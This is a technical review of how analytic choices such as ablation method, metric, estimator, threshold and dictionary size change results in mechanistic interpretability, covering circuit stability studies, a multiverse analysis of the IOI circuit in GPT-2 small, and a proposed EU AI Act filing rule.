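Researchers may fail to report a choice because they don't realise they made one. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) gives the example of ablating an SAE feature. The effect varies from token to token, and researchers usually measure it at the token where the feature is most active. That token depends on the SAE, so comparing two SAEs can mean measuring at two different places in the text. Noël left this choice out of an earlier draft because the convention did not look like a choice. Such unnoticed choices resemble Gelman and Loken's forking paths.

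If a paper reports a choice but does not vary it, others can repeat the analysis but cannot tell whether another option would have changed the result. *CircuitKIT* reported the threshold and seed for its IOI check but used only one value of each. Repeating the check with the same settings would test the software, but not whether the result depends on those settings.

A choice can also look fixed when researchers tried several options and reported only the best. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a comparison of two ways to control which language a model writes in. A method based on the original activations scored 84.5, and one based on SAE features scored 42.3. But the selected settings used layer 20 for one method and layer 25 for the other, and the layers available to each method also differed. They therefore conclude that the gap cannot be attributed to the SAE alone.

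When researchers vary a choice and show every result, readers can see whether the conclusion depends on it. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) tabulates results for three dictionary sizes, several sparsity levels and different activation functions. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) states its main settings and then varies dictionary size, sparsity and how it combines tokens. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which tests interpretability methods on models trained to have particular quirks, compares several layers, whereas an earlier study had focused on the middle one. *CIRCUS* (2026) reports how often each connection appears in a circuit across a family of settings.

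A single paper can vary some choices and hold others fixed. The table in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* covers many combinations, all from layer 12 of one model. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the text, the sample of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels, but used one model to score all the labels.

Even a full multiverse analysis has to leave out some options. *Explanation Multiplicity* took all its options from published software, so it omitted optimal ablation, a published method that the software did not include. Its seven ablation methods and four kinds of corrupted prompt gave 22 distinct combinations instead of 28, because two of the methods never use a corrupted prompt.

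### How often papers report or vary their choices

There appears to be no audit of how often interpretability papers leave analytic choices unreported, report them without varying them, or vary them and show every result. A few smaller audits cover related questions.

Noël's audit is the closest. It covers five papers that measured the effect of ablating a single SAE feature. In the sections Noël reviewed, four did not state the token at which they measured the effect, and the fifth used one token chosen by the researchers. None reported adjusting the effect for the size of the change to the activations. Noël stresses that the audit shows only what the papers report, and that some researchers probably took precautions they did not describe. Five papers using one method are also far too few to represent the field.

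Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Of ten papers, three included a partial sensitivity analysis (some check of how the conclusions might change) and seven included none. They chose the papers deliberately and say that the results do not estimate how common the practice is. They extended the audit to 30 papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, where a sensitivity analysis could easily go unmentioned.

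*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared the wording of papers' claims with the strength of their evidence. It did not count analytic choices. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding of the papers. The study warns against using its results to argue that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

Existing rules mostly address reporting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that covers whether authors have given all the settings needed to understand their results, including how they chose them. The checklist also covers error bars, and the researchers responded by running three random seeds. Running several seeds shows how much a result varies by chance under one set of choices, but not how it would change with a different layer or dictionary size.

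Two proposals from 2026 would require fuller reporting. Van der Ben and colleagues propose that papers scoring feature labels state the text, the sampling method, the number of samples and the labelling model, and include at least one measure of how stable the scores are. Noël asks researchers who ablate features to report the range of results across different ways of training the SAE, instead of a single comparison.

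## Circuits: experiments that change one choice at a time

Miller and colleagues tested how much a circuit's score depends on how researchers measure it, covering more variations than an earlier comparison by Zhang and Nanda. They kept three published circuits fixed and changed only the test, so any change in the score came from the test.

### Scoring the IOI circuit again

For IOI, the faithfulness score is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. Let M(x) be the full model's output on prompt x, and F(x) its output with everything outside the circuit ablated.

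faithfulness = 100% × [F(x)right name − F(x)wrong name] / [M(x)right name − M(x)wrong name]

A score of 100% means that the circuit separates the two names as far as the full model does, and a negative score means that it ranks the wrong name above the correct one.

Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. They ablated nodes by replacing their activations with averages, and left the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions named in the circuit.

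| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Use resampled activations instead of averages | Falls (not significantly when ablating edges) |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Falls |
| Average over more prompts | Rises steadily |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises substantially |

The first change matters most, because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges. When a researcher ablates only nodes, the heads in the circuit can still pass information along connections that the circuit leaves out. For example, the previous token heads, which copy information from the word before, can still send information directly to the name mover heads. The 87% was therefore measured on a circuit with more connections than the published one.

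The size of the averaging set may have been an accident. In a blog post about the paper, Miller and colleagues report that about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%. They noticed that the public IOI code divides the requested number of prompts among all the sentence templates, and suspect that the original code did the same. They think an average over a few prompts still contains some information about particular names, which pushes the model towards particular wrong answers.

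### How a score can exceed 100%

Some parts of a model work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two "negative name mover" heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. An ablation that weakens such components can make the gap between the names larger than in the full model. This is a possible explanation for the 150%, but Miller and colleagues did not trace that result to particular components.

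Division can also produce very large scores when the full model's gap is small. If the full model's gap is 4 and the circuit's is 6, the score is 150%. If the full model's gap is 0.02 and the circuit's is 2.02, the score is 10,100%, although the circuit is off by 2 in both cases. Miller and colleagues found some prompts with scores over 10,000%.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, confirmed that the extreme scores come mostly from prompts on which the full model's effect is close to zero. The absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be small on those prompts. They concluded that this variation between prompts is largely harmless.

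That explains the extremes better than the ordinary prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores could differ by up to 50 percentage points even within the middle half of the prompts. The circuit matched the model on average partly because scores that were too high offset scores that were too low. They recommend testing circuits on the worst case as well as the average.

### The ablation helps to define the task

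The other two circuits were just as sensitive. One comes from a model that recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. The circuit could pick the right sport with average activations as replacements, but its accuracy fell to zero with resampled activations. An average over many players favours no sport, so a model reduced to averages guesses correctly a third of the time. A resampled activation comes from a player of a different sport and pushes the model towards that wrong answer. The original researchers were not looking for the complete circuit, so this result does not refute their findings.

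Miller and colleagues then studied tiny models compiled from a written program, whose workings researchers know exactly. One of these models reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". The program has two correct circuits, one for each kind of ablation, because one of the model's connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection when the ablation replaces the activation with zeros, which destroys the position information, but not when it resamples the activation from another input, which leaves the information intact.

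This had already distorted an earlier evaluation, which tested three automatic search algorithms on these models and found that none fully recovered the known circuits. The algorithms replaced activations with resampled ones (or approximated doing so), while the "known" circuits assumed that ablated activations were set to zero. Two of the algorithms also ablated nodes, although the circuits consisted of edges. When Miller and colleagues removed both mismatches, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

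They conclude that a set of prompts has no best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric. In IOI, replacing activations with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that work that out. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

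A reader of the blog post objected that any question has a correct ablation if the researcher asks it clearly enough. Miller and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. Some differences in score therefore arise because researchers are answering different questions, as in the football study, where analysts could reasonably estimate different quantities. Other differences come from choices that don't change the question, such as averaging over four prompts instead of a hundred.

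### A circuit as an estimate

Miller and colleagues mostly tested circuits that others had already found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard asked how consistently repeated searches find the same circuit. They treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that a researcher makes in three steps.

1. Score each connection on each prompt. The researcher runs the model normally, then again with that connection's activation replaced by its value on a corrupted prompt. The effect is the change in the output. If the gap between the names falls from 4 to 3, the effect is −1.

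2. Average the effects over a dataset. The average estimates the connection's expected effect over all prompts of that kind.

3. Apply a selection rule, such as a cut-off, to decide which connections belong to the circuit.

The last step resembles thresholding a brain map, since a slightly different dataset can move a connection across the cut-off.

Calculating the effects exactly takes two runs of the model per connection per prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so 1,000 prompts take about 65 million runs. Most researchers instead use an approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the difference between a connection's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as the activation does. EAP scores every connection at once. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean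 and corrupted prompts.

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb to match the noun) and Greater-Than (completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt).

### Effects vary even when nothing is approximated

They calculated every effect exactly for GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. So a connection that matters a lot for one sentence may matter much less for another of the same kind, and a better approximation can't remove that variation. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

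This does not by itself make the average unreliable. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. Connections with effects far above the cut-off should then appear in almost every circuit, and the instability should be concentrated among those near it. More data should also make the circuits more stable. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which searched for circuits in image-recognition models, the overlap between repeated searches rose steadily with the number of examples.

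### Resampling and rewording the prompts

Méloux and colleagues next changed the dataset in three ways and reran the whole search each time. They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the original prompts, generated new prompts of the same general kind, and paraphrased the prompts. In the table, the first number is the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. The number in brackets is the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

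| Task and model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 (21%) | 0.74 (24%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 (21%) | 0.51 (18%) | 0.85 (17%) |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) | 0.88 (16%) |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 (69%) | 0.76 (22%) | 0.74 (18%) |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.89 (1%) |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 (80%) | 0.80 (77%) | not tested |
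| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 (75%) | 0.77 (74%) | not tested |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 (8%) | 1.00 (6%) | not tested |
| Published average | 0.56 (44%) | 0.79 (30%) | 0.80 (15%) |

The averages are not quite comparable, because only two of the three columns include the agreement task. On the five rows all three columns share, the average overlap is 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, and the average error is 38%, 16% and 15%.

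GPT-2 small's perfect agreement score is weak evidence of stability. With the default settings, its circuit had a single connection, so two circuits could only match completely or not at all. Some of the Llama circuits gave a different output from the full model on two thirds or more of the prompts, so we can't infer much from their instability about how stable a good circuit would be.

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than the individual connections are to sampling noise. But a set of new prompts contains sampling noise too. The error for Llama on IOI also fell from 66% to 15% between the first two columns, so the datasets probably differed in some other way, such as their size.

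Wu and colleagues found much less agreement across wordings. They identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The two results may be compatible, since Méloux and colleagues averaged effects over a dataset before selecting a circuit, and an average over several templates can stay stable even if no single template uses the resulting circuit. Wu and colleagues found the same dependence on templates in IOI and Greater-Than, and doubt that a complete circuit for a whole task can be found.

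They had more success with sampling noise. EAP-IG gives the same weight to the gradient at every point between the corrupted and clean prompts, even if the activation changes mostly at the start. Suppose an activation rises by 8 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and by 2 in the second half, where it is 3. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 10 by the average gradient of 2 and gets 20. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the rise in the same half and gets 8 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 14. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. So some of the instability comes from the approximation, and better methods can reduce it.

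### Changing the estimator and the corrupted prompt

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the search settings. They compared the circuit from each of seven settings with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. The table gives their results for IOI, with the number of connections in each circuit.

| Setting (estimator, aggregation, replacement value) | GPT-2 small: size, overlap, error | Llama Instruct: size, overlap, error |
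|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted prompt | 12, 0.39, 10% | 3, 0.29, 69% |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, corrupted prompt | 5, 0.04, 10% | 12, 0.13, 69% |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median, corrupted prompt | 20, 1.00, 11% | 6, 1.00, 69% |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, corrupted prompt | 20, 1.00, 11% | 7, 0.18, 69% |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, average | 20, 1.00, 12% | 7, 0.18, 72% |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, average by position | 21, 0.78, 14% | 6, 1.00, 82% |
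| Gradient at the two end points only, sum, corrupted prompt | 19, 0.70, 11% | 9, 0.07, 69% |

In GPT-2 small, the choice of estimator mattered far more than the aggregation or the replacement value. A circuit of five connections had almost the same error as the median circuit, though the two shared only one connection. A low error therefore doesn't show that another researcher would find the same circuit. In the Llama model, two settings produced the same six connections, but their errors were 69% and 82%. This difference must come from how the researchers tested the circuits, as Miller and colleagues would predict.

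In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a similar dependence on the estimator across five larger models and six tasks. They compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal. For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23 for heads and MLPs and 0.16 for individual neurons. Circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 for heads and MLPs, so at that level a circuit depended more on the method than on the task.

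Their results also depended on granularity. At the level of heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on the task by about as much as ablating another task's circuit (a difference of 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG). At the level of neurons, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more. A researcher who studied neurons could therefore conclude that circuits are specific to their tasks, while one who studied heads and MLPs could conclude that they are not. The kind of ablation mattered less, since their conclusions held whether they replaced activations with zeros or averages.

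How to corrupt the prompt is another choice. Instead of changing a name, a researcher can add random noise to the model's numerical representation of the words. Méloux and colleagues tried nine noise levels in GPT-2 small, from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the level, and the overlap between them was most erratic around 0.2. They point out that the noise level affects whether the experiment finds components that respond to small disturbances or to large ones. Few researchers intend to make that choice when they pick a noise level.

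### A stable core

Two searches can find related mechanisms and still have a low Jaccard index. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits found with three random seeds. On IOI the median overlap was 0.53, but 93% of the smaller circuit typically lay inside the larger one. The overlap was 205 times what two random circuits of the same sizes would share. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how far the circuit extends.

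When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Of the 32,491 possible connections, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and a handful appeared in more than 80% of them. The circuits came from the same small part of the network but differed in which connections they included. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap measure counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by connections that vary.

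*CIRCUS* looks for such a core by keeping only connections that appear under all 25 of its settings. These made up 2.5% of the connections and had on average about 70 times the influence of connections that appeared under just one setting. But how often a connection appeared only weakly predicted how much ablating it changed the output (rank correlation 0.29).

### Reporting stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish a circuit rerun the search on at least 100 bootstrap resamples and report the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits, along with the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and ask for an explicit warning below that. Only one of the eight combinations of task and model in their own bootstrap test meets this minimum, and its circuit has a single connection.

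They also ask researchers to justify their settings, test how other settings change the circuit, and vary the intervention. Bootstrap resampling alone would miss the differences in the IOI table, because each setting could return much the same circuit on every resample but a different circuit from the other settings. One would expect instability if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, but Méloux and colleagues stress that small samples and approximation error can also cause it.

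A different approach is to build stability into the search. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each prompt at random with a fixed probability, run an existing search on what remains, and repeat this many times. A connection enters the circuit if it wins more than a set share of the votes, and the method abstains when the votes are too divided. With high confidence, the decisions it does make will stay the same if someone adds, removes or swaps up to r prompts, where

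r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here p is the probability of deleting a prompt and τ is the share of votes required. If p and τ are both 0.9, r is 4, so protection against four changed prompts requires searches that each use only about a tenth of the data. On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones at equal or better accuracy. The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, so a researcher who switches to another estimator or ablation method may still get a different circuit.

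## Circuits: a pre-registered grid of 15,840 analyses

Changing one choice at a time shows which choices matter, but not how often two reasonable researchers who may differ on several choices would reach different conclusions. The closest thing interpretability has to a full multiverse analysis is *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint by Ajay Pravin Mahale dated August 2026. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under every combination of seven choices, and turned each circuit into a plain statement about which layers of the network perform the task. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time.

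### The grid

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective (the measure of the output that the search uses to score connections) | 7 |
| Ablation method and type of corrupted prompt | 22 combinations |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold the circuit has to meet | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale ran them all with the software library that Miller and colleagues had released. The options combine to give 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed every time on the library's standard task. Mahale did not repair it because the study was also testing the library. The other six objectives gave 15,840 specifications.

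Before the main run, Mahale published the analysis plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Under the plan, the evidence would count as unstable if the flip rate exceeded 20%. These steps prevented Mahale from adjusting the analysis after seeing the results, but they can't show that the grid included the right options.

### From a circuit to a statement

Two researchers could list different connections and still draw the same conclusion about the model. Mahale therefore wrote a fixed program that assigns each circuit one of nine statements, based on which layers contain most of it (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model for this step because variation in its output would have been mixed with variation between the circuits.

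The program removes the variation that real analysts would add when putting their circuit results into words, as the NARPS organisers' common rule did for brain maps.

The cut-offs between the size classes are open to criticism because a different set could change the flip rate. Mahale tried nine alternatives, and the flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%. Leaving size out of the statement lowered it to 57%.

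### Working out the flip rate

Of the 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a statement. The last column below gives the probability that two different analyses drawn at random both produce that statement.

| Statement | Analyses | Share | Both analyses give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 3,107 | 41.1% | 16.88% |
| Late layers, sparse | 2,153 | 28.5% | 8.11% |
| Late layers, moderate | 657 | 8.7% | 0.75% |
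| Late layers, distributed | 489 | 6.5% | 0.42% |
| Early layers, sparse | 477 | 6.3% | 0.40% |
| Middle layers, moderate | 283 | 3.7% | 0.14% |
| Middle layers, sparse | 269 | 3.6% | 0.13% |
| Middle layers, distributed | 90 | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| Early layers, moderate | 36 | 0.5% | 0.00% |

The chance that the first analysis gives the commonest statement is 3,107/7,561. If it does, 3,106 of the remaining 7,560 analyses agree with it, so the chance that both give that statement is 3,107/7,561 × 3,106/7,560, or 16.88%. The last column adds up to 26.84%, which is the probability that the two analyses agree. The flip rate is the rest, 73.16%. In symbols, with n analyses giving a particular statement and N analyses in all:

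flip rate = 1 − [sum of n(n − 1) over all statements] / [N(N − 1)]

The flip rate would reach its maximum, about 89%, if all nine statements were equally common, so the observed rate is about four fifths of the maximum. Mahale gives a 95% interval of 72.5% to 73.8%. The interval is narrow because it reflects only the sampling of specifications from this grid, and it does not apply to other grids, models or tasks.

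For the same model and task, one of the two most common statements places the behaviour in the early layers and the other places it in the late layers. Across all nine statements, 47.9% of analyses place it in the early layers and 43.6% in the late layers, so in about 42% of pairs, one analysis places it early and the other late.

### How different the circuits were

The median pair of circuits shared 4% of the connections that appeared in either, a Jaccard index of 0.04. Only 1% of pairs had an index above 0.8, the minimum average that Méloux and colleagues suggest for calling a circuit stable. The average index was 0.14, about 45 times the value expected for random circuits of the median size (200 connections).

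The 4% overlap makes the circuits look less related than they were, because their sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.1%, and such pairs make up 18% of all pairs, so a good part of the low overlap comes from size alone.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that structurally different circuits can perform the same computation. Mahale tested this by checking whether two circuits got the same prompts right, and found that they agreed on 60%. But two circuits that each succeed on a random 70% of prompts would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

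The number makes that conclusion look more secure than it is. The smallest circuits got about 51% of prompts right, close to chance for a choice between two names, so there was little behaviour to compare. The largest got about 95% right, so any two of them could differ only on the few prompts that one of them got wrong.

### What standardising one choice would achieve

A standards body might hope to solve the problem by requiring everyone to make the same choice. For each of the seven choices, Mahale estimated the effect by recalculating the flip rate using only pairs of analyses that shared an option, such as the same metric.

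| Choice that both analyses share | Flip rate | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | |
| Metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Ablation method | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Random seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The choice of metric affects the results most, and the random seed has almost no effect. Running a search with several seeds, a common way to show that a result is reliable, would therefore have missed almost all of the disagreement in this grid.

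The large effect of the metric also raises doubts about whether all these analyses belong together. In its *SMART App*, a tool for planning multiverse analyses, META-REP advises researchers to include only defensible pipelines that test the same effect with comparable precision. Mahale's four metrics include sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works on its own, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output worsens when the circuit is ablated. GPT-2 small has backup heads that can take over from ablated ones, so a circuit may do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Researchers who use different metrics are therefore partly asking different questions. But analyses that shared a metric also disagreed 59% of the time.

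Each row of the table fixes only one choice, but some choices may matter more in combination. Mahale found that the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt accounted for 79% of the variation in log circuit size, while the metric accounted for less than 1%. Since size strongly affects the statement, fixing both the ablation method and the corrupted prompt might reduce the flip rate by more than the two small reductions in the table suggest.

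### The analyses that produced nothing

Of the 15,840 analyses, 8,279 (52.3%) yielded no circuit because nothing met the threshold under the chosen metric. These cases were spread very unevenly across the grid.

| Metric | Analyses kept | Analyses discarded | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 13 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 2,493 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 2,690 | 67.9% |
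| Sufficiency | 877 | 3,083 | 77.9% |

Each of the four metrics was used in a quarter of the planned analyses, but 52% of the analyses that produced a statement used comprehensiveness. The 73.2% therefore mostly describes results for circuits judged by comprehensiveness. Mahale had noticed the imbalance in a small trial and disclosed it before registering the plan, but kept the threshold rule.

How to treat the missing analyses is itself a choice. A researcher whose settings found no circuit would probably change them, and her paper would not mention the failure. If "no circuit found" counted as a tenth possible answer, the flip rate over all 15,840 analyses would be about 67%, so the evidence would still look unstable.

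### Holding circuit size fixed

Circuit size followed from the seven choices rather than being one of them, because the threshold determined how many connections a circuit needed. Of the 7,561 circuits, 33% had 10 connections and 27% had 10,000. The table compares only circuits of the same size, and shows how often random sets of connections of that size would give different statements.

| Connections | Circuits | Flip rate | Flip rate of random circuits |
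|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Among pairs of equal size, the flip rate is 27%, well below 73.2% but still above the 20% that Mahale had set in advance. Much of the disagreement therefore arose because some analyses selected small circuits and others selected large ones. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came mostly from the two largest sizes, and the "sparse" statements came from small circuits by definition. This makes the contradiction between early and late layers less surprising, but a reader of a single analysis would still see only one of the two answers.

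All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, and they supply about 40% of the pairs in the 27% average disagreement rate. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, pairs of equal size led to different statements about 45% of the time.

The perfect agreement among the largest circuits reveals little about the network. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections, which are chosen without any search, always give the same statement too, because they touch all 156 of GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLPs.

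At equal sizes, Mahale's discovered circuits had a lower flip rate than random ones (27% against 42%). Pooling all sizes reverses the order, with 73% for the discovered circuits and 68% for the random ones, which misleadingly suggests that the search was worse than chance. Mahale explicitly rejects the reading that discovered circuits are no better than random. Their advantage comes from the small circuits, however, since the random ones agree more between 500 and 2,000 connections.

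The same problem affected another registered result. Overall, the statements differed from one another 33 percentage points more often than the circuits' behaviour did. At six of the ten sizes, the gap was below the registered minimum of 10 points, and at five of those six it was negative. Mahale recommends that multiverse analyses report results within each size as well as overall when their specifications select objects of different sizes.

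The smallest circuits, which make up a third of the results, got only about half of the prompts right. A careful researcher would not publish such a circuit as an explanation of IOI, even if every setting that produced it was defensible. Some of the 73.2% is therefore disagreement among explanations that most researchers would have discarded. But the flip rate was between 43% and 57% for circuits of 500 to 2,000 connections, so excluding the smallest circuits would not remove the instability.

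### One author, one small model

The study has a single author and covers one task in a small, old model. Mahale says this narrow scope is the limitation most likely to change the result, but does not predict in which direction. Larger models have more components, so a circuit could be in more places.

Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model with a different architecture that can do the same task. The plan covers 924 searches, uses three random seeds instead of five, and defines what would count as a successful replication. Mahale had not run it as of August 2026, and no result appears to have been published by early December. A second task has been designed but not run.

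Mahale calls the measured flip rate a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible methods. This doesn't follow, since adding methods would lower the rate if most of them led to the most common statement.

Mahale also has an interest in the subject as the developer of Glassbox, a toolkit that turns circuit analyses into draft documentation for the EU AI Act. Selling compliance documentation made with Glassbox requires a commercial licence. This interest does not obviously explain the study's main result, which weakens the case for using circuits this way, but it may matter more for the rule that Mahale proposes.

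### A filing rule for EU documentation

Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could serve as evidence for regulators. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 11* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to draw up technical documentation before a system goes on the market and keep it up to date, so that authorities can assess whether the system complies. *Annex IV* lists the required contents, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures that help the organisations using a system to interpret its outputs. *Article 86* separately gives people the right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them.

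Mahale wrote one version of the statements for the people who oversee a system and another for the people its decisions affect, each at three levels of detail. The version for affected people puts the most influential part of the input first. At the coarsest level, this version has only two possible statements, and the statement still flipped in 39.5% of pairs.

The law does not require circuits. Annex IV names no interpretability method, and it lists the general logic among a system's design specifications, so an ordinary description of how the system works may be enough. Mahale's argument applies to providers who offer a circuit as part of their evidence.

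The duty also does not yet apply to many of the systems it will cover. The EU has postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason.

Mahale proposes a rule that such standards could include. A provider who wants to file a claim based on a circuit would:

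1. list the analytic choices and the options a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each;
2. publish the program that turns circuits into statements;
3. run the grid, and calculate the flip rate and the share of analyses that give the commonest statement;
4. file the claim only if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated level of disagreement;
5. report the discarded analyses and break down any overall figure by group.

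A tolerance of 10% requires at least 90% of the analyses to agree. Mahale registered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the IOI evidence failed all three, with 41% of analyses giving the most common statement. The coarsest statement for affected people came closest, at 73% against the 80% required by the 20% tolerance.

One practical advantage of the rule is that a regulator would not have to decide which ablation method or metric is correct. But the share depends on the list of options, which the provider draws up. A provider could include several near-identical methods that support the claim, each with a citation, and leave out one that contradicts it. The regulator would then have to judge whether the list was fair, which brings back part of the technical dispute the rule was meant to avoid.

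Vague claims pass the rule more easily than precise ones. In the IOI grid, all analyses of circuits with 5,000 or more connections agree, so a provider who considered only those circuits could file the claim at any tolerance. Random circuits of that size would also pass. The five steps don't require a comparison with random circuits or a minimum level of faithfulness, so a claim could satisfy the rule without explaining how the system works.

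## Features and probes: dictionary size, layer, threshold and prompts

An SAE produces a list of features that a researcher then labels, ablates or feeds to a probe. Her results depend on that list, which depends on settings that she or whoever trained the SAE chose. Most evidence on these settings comes from experiments that change one at a time.

### Dictionary size

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a single, complete list of the features a network uses, none of which could be broken down further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features.

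Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries by matching features according to the cosine similarity of their directions. A feature's direction is the list of numbers it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Two directions have a similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. Features above 0.7 tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same thing twice.

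The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 that did not closely match anything in the SAE with 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". The other 879 each matched one of the smaller SAE's 768 features, so some must have matched the same one. This is feature splitting, in which one broad feature becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In an example from earlier work, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded text.

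A larger SAE can also combine features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time, so the larger SAE tends to learn "blue square", although this adds no information to "blue" and "square". A researcher using the small SAE would conclude that the network represents colour and shape separately, while one using the larger SAE might conclude that the network has a concept of blue squares.

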